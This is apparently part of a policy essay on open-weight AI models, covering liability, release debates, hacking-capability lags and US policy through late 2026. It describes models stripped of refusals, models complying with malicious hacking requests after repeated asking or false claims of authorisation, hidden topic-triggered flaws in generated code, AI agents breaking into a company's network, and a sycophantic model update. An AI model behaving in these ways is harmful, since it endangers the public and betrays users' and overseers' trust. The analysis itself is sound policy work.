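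Licences also typically include terms meant to protect the developer. Apache 2.0, for example, offers no warranty and limits the developer's liability as far as the law allows. These terms can affect a claim by someone who used the model under the licence, but a stranger harmed by that person's use never accepted them.

### When the modifier is anonymous

Suppose someone using a false name downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals for $20 and uploads the result. A criminal then uses the modified model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. The criminal is the most obvious person to hold responsible, but the police may never find them.

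The modifier used far less compute than the one-third threshold and so isn't a provider under the EU guidelines. Those rules apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's free upload might fall outside them no matter how much compute was used. Prosecutors might charge the modifier with helping the criminal, but they would have to identify the modifier and usually prove that the modifier knew something about the crime.

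The original developer is easy to find. If its model has systemic risk, it must assess and reduce that risk in the EU. The Commission justifies the one-third rule by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it should foresee those of many smaller ones. Removing refusals is cheap and is among the easiest modifications to foresee. The Commission could fine a developer that ignored the possibility, but a fine wouldn't compensate the patient.

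To get compensation, the patient would need to bring a civil claim. Hacker and Holweg examine liability alongside the AI Act for this reason in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. To show negligence, the patient would typically have to prove that publishing the weights was careless and caused the injury, even though one stranger altered the model and another carried out the attack.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and doesn't require proof of carelessness when a product is defective. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it takes on the manufacturer's liability. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could cover the anonymous upload. The original developer could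 argue that its own version wasn't defective.

The site that hosted the altered model is also easy to find. Under EU law, a host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. But a model without refusals may not be illegal in itself, so the host might have had no duty to remove it before the attack.

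## The dispute over releasing weights

If someone is injured after a third party alters a published model, the law may leave them with nobody to sue, so much of the argument is about whether the developer should publish the weights at all. The argument intensified in July 2026, when American companies were adopting cheap Chinese open-weight models and some US officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using them.

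### The letter and the reply

Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, initially signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers control over their own data. They accepted that the risks are "real and distinct", because a developer loses control of weights it has published and modified versions are hard to trace. But they asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

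Google and OpenAI were not among the letter's first signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that both signed over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists them along with Amazon and many smaller companies, but Anthropic never signed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked instead for keeping powerful chips out of China, action against large-scale distillation of American models,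 and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Neither side wants a ban, and both would address improper distillation through targeted measures. Amodei objected mainly to two claims in the letter: that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in each case, and wanted tests to settle such questions before release.

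Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and were preparing to list their shares. The chip controls Amodei wants would reduce Nvidia's sales and slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the safety concerns are genuine, but warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). OpenAI's signature shows that a company's business model doesn't fully predict its position.

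### Marginal risk and the lag of open models

In a 2024 paper, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible. An assessor has to identify a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, look for evidence that open models make it worse, and consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that the existing research was mostly too thin to answer these questions.

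A rough formula shows what the answer depends on:

added harm ≈ (h_new − h_old) × T

Here h_old is the harm per month with the models people can already get, h_new is the harm per month once the new model is released, and T is the number of months before someone else would have published a comparable model. If a release would raise successful attacks from 20 to 26 a month, and a competitor would publish an equally capable model three months later anyway, the release adds (26 − 20) × 3 = 18 attacks in total.

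The weakness of this reasoning is that every developer can use it. If there are 20 attacks a month and five releases each add six more, the total rises to 50, though each developer could truthfully claim to have added little. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends judging Chinese models by their absolute capabilities and not only by how far behind they are.

The usual measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is the time between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the closed model it matches. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them in simulated company networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the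 maker of the Firefox browser, has published a broader estimate.

| Estimate by | Open-weight models | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | About 4 months |
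| Mozilla | Leading models, September 2026 | General capability | Just over 4 months |

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune a model for a particular kind of attack, which might shorten the lag.

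Models that lag in skill can be much cheaper to use. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far through the main simulated attack.

An open model can add risk even when it is four months behind a closed model already on sale, because the closed model comes with its provider's safeguards. For a criminal, the relevant comparison is with the best model they could already run without those safeguards. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 therefore depends more on its improvement over GLM-5.2 than on how far it trailed OpenAI's Astra.

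### No recall and no patch

AISI calls the misuse risk from publishing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". OpenAI could return users to the earlier GPT-4o after its sycophantic update, but it could not have replaced copies on other people's machines.

Supporters of open weights answer that permanence is also a benefit. AISI itself notes that users can rely on an open-weight model as a base because no provider can change or retire it. The signatories of the July letter add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

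The permanence of a release makes mistakes more serious, though it isn't harmful in itself. This strengthens the case for waiting while tests are still producing useful evidence, because a developer can publish later but can't withdraw weights it has already published. The argument for delay weakens once waiting longer would teach the developer nothing.

The ability to fine-tune makes patching harder still. Suppose Alibaba found a flaw in Qwen, its open-weight model, and published corrected weights. Anyone running the original could download them, but anyone who had fine-tuned it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights. Hugging Face hosts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, and the corrected weights would not automatically fix any of them.

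### Misuse after modification

Some people remove the refusals from open-weight models and publish the modified copies. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that the people who do this are "not adding in new behaviour". *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told one such model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct, and Flick cautions that nobody may have checked how accurately such models answer questions the originals refused.

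Fine-tuning adds more to misuse when the original model reliably refuses harmful requests. AISI's testers met little resistance from recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but complied when the testers asked again a few times. GLM-5.3 often went along with malicious requests that claimed to be authorised exercises, even before anyone altered its weights. Anyone who can run these models already has most of what they need to misuse them. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, although few people could match the training that made GLM-5.3 so good at hacking.

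MacCarthy supports testing open models and rejects the argument that safeguards are pointless because people can remove them. He points out that customers can also fine-tune safety training out of closed models, and nobody takes that as a reason to omit it. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because a closed model's provider can withdraw the customised model if it notices the change.

### Whether wide access helps defenders

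The best-known example in favour of open weights comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into its network in July, the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the exposed passwords inside the company.

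Hugging Face's account therefore supports the reports that it used an open-weight model after closed ones refused, although the closed models did not refuse all of the work. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part" of it.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The attacking agents ran on closed models. A closed provider could solve part of the problem for defenders by verifying security teams in advance, though the teams would still have to send it sensitive data. Hugging Face describes only running GLM-5.2, not fine-tuning it, so the episode is evidence for access to weights but not for any benefit of changing them.

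Amodei offers biology as a counterexample. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Defenders against hacking are in a better position because they can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone. The letter's comparison with open-source software is therefore more convincing for hacking than for biology.

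Even in hacking, it matters whether attackers or defenders get a capability first. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Defenders would lose that time if developers released the weights of their best models immediately.

Fine-tuning also helps defenders. A company could train a model on its own network records to recognise unusual activity. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team. But removing refusals helps investigators and attackers alike, since both may need a model to process the same malicious code.

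### Power over what models say and do

If a few companies control the only capable models, they also control what those models will discuss and who may use them. The signatories of the July letter call such models "single points of failure". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that a government could use this concentration to interfere with people's access to information.

The US government can quickly cut off access to a hosted model, as it did in June 2026. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Such a shutdown would not have interrupted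 a company running a model it had already downloaded.

But running a model unchanged protects a user only from losing access. The developer's choices about what the model says are still in the weights. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation in which CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when testers ran the downloaded weights. A user has to fine-tune the model to change that, as Perplexity did when it retrained R1. Fine-tuning probably adds more to this claim than to the other five in the dispute.

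The freedom to retrain a model is limited because people can only train away behaviours they know about. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet, even if the subject was irrelevant to the task. A person correcting the model's answers about Tibet might never think to check its code. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

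Most users will never fine-tune a model. They will use whatever a base developer or a modifier provides, so publishing weights gives more companies, but not everyone, the power to change a model.

### Customer control and privacy

Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating why American companies choose Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees they choose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb said that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility".

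Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. It had to be able to modify the weights, because any competitor could have offered the original. The privacy benefit of released weights depends less on modification. A company gets most of it by running the model on its own machines, and fine-tuning locally keeps the training data private too.

Many customers use open models through a hosting company, so their requests still leave their own machines, although they can choose among several hosts. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, reported that 60% of the tokens in American requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure covers only OpenRouter's traffic, so it excludes people who go directly to OpenAI and companies that run open models privately.

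Price may matter more to these customers than control. The committees found that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but they didn't evaluate the cost of running a model privately. Customers who control a model also take on work that a provider would otherwise do. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files against their hashes and treats everything a model produces as untrusted.

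### Competition with China

According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China concluded that Beijing is using open weights to make other countries dependent on it, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Uren notes that Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have released open-weight models, but none as good as the Chinese ones.

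Several writers conclude that restricting American open models would make this worse. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will build on open models regardless of US policy, so ending American releases would push them towards Chinese models.

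Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter whether that government publishes its models. The most dangerous model might be one that its developer trains in secret and gives only to the army. Amodei may be right about military power and the others right about markets, since a country could lead in one and not the other.

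A company that has fine-tuned a model must train again and repeat its tests if it switches to another, so switching is harder than for a company that only runs the model. But a company that depends on a Chinese open-weight model can keep using its copy if China stops publishing new ones. It would gradually fall behind, though it wouldn't lose its product overnight, as it could with a hosted service.

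### US policy up to December 2026

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them yet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more supportive, encouraging developers to publish open models.

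After a June 2026 executive order, the White House prepared a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), citing three unnamed sources in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the scheme would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, adds that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. Two weeks later, the White House named 15 technologies critical to national security, which did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

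Despite the exemption, the administration was still concerned about Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on audits and internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

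Congress has considered both promoting open models and restricting them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). On 20 November, the chairmen of the two House committees made 12 recommendations, including a national programme to build American open-weight models with public computing power.

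The next Congress may want a different policy. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses in November and that Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill, to expand incident reporting. On 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating limits on chip exports for the annual defence bill.

### What each proposal could do after publication

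Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject the choice between fully open and fully closed release. Most current proposals fall between the two, and they differ greatly in what they could still achieve after people have downloaded the weights.

Pre-release testing has the widest support. MacCarthy and Amodei both want it to cover open and closed models. For an open model, testers would need to examine versions fine-tuned for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Somebody also needs the authority to stop a release, which a voluntary scheme doesn't provide. Foreign developers are also a difficulty. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling in the United States, while Amodei thinks effective testing would need China's agreement.

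Testing a model after publication can help people prepare for its risks, though it can't make the model safer. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and the federal cybersecurity agency to issue alerts. Testers could also repeat their tests when someone finds a better way to fine-tune the model.

A staged release gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems before the weights are published. If they fix 5% of the remaining systems each day, they will have fixed about 51% after two weeks (the delay Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3) and 99.8% after four months. Real progress would be slower, since some owners never install updates. The repairs remain useful after publication. But a staged release tests only part of the danger, because people using a hosted version can't try altering the weights unless the developer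 arranges it.

Export controls can apply to models or to chips. Controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are. According to an article in Just Security, this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and focusing instead on the firms that provide access to models. Khawam thinks controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

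Restricting access to chips is one possible form of control, because people need chips to use a model even when its weights are freely available. A shortage would limit how many copies someone could run and how large a successor they could train. It would do much less to stop people from removing a model's refusals, which takes very little computing power, so chip controls affect future models more than those already published.

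The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, they would get the antitrust safe harbour they want, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without facing claims of collusion. The institute admits that the target is narrow, since a model would have to outperform Chinese ones, be safe enough to publish and pose no threat to the developers' intellectual property.

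After a model's weights are published, a release schedule could help ordinary users by giving them a newer model to move to when someone finds a flaw. It wouldn't affect a criminal who kept the old copy. It could also pressure evaluators to approve a model because its release date was near, so the schedule is worthwhile only if evaluators can force a developer to delay the release.

A ban is the hardest proposal to enforce. In July, members of the House introduced a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown order could stop a hosted model almost at once, but it couldn't delete copies of released weights on private machines.

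MacCarthy, who would ban only models that fail a safety assessment, replies that a ban can work without reaching every copy. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. The argument is more plausible for a model as large as GLM-5.3 than for one that runs on a laptop. US law could not reach foreign hosts without international agreement.

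Fine-tuning makes even this limited ban harder to apply. A hosting site can recognise a banned file by its hash, but not an altered copy that someone uploads under a new name. If the ban covered every model derived from the original, it could also prohibit legitimate products such as Anysphere's.

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House chairmen recommend a narrower ban, which would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. The government could enforce this even after the weights are published, because it can inspect its own systems and set terms for its contractors. The ban would protect those systems from hidden faults in the models, but not from an attacker using the same models against them.
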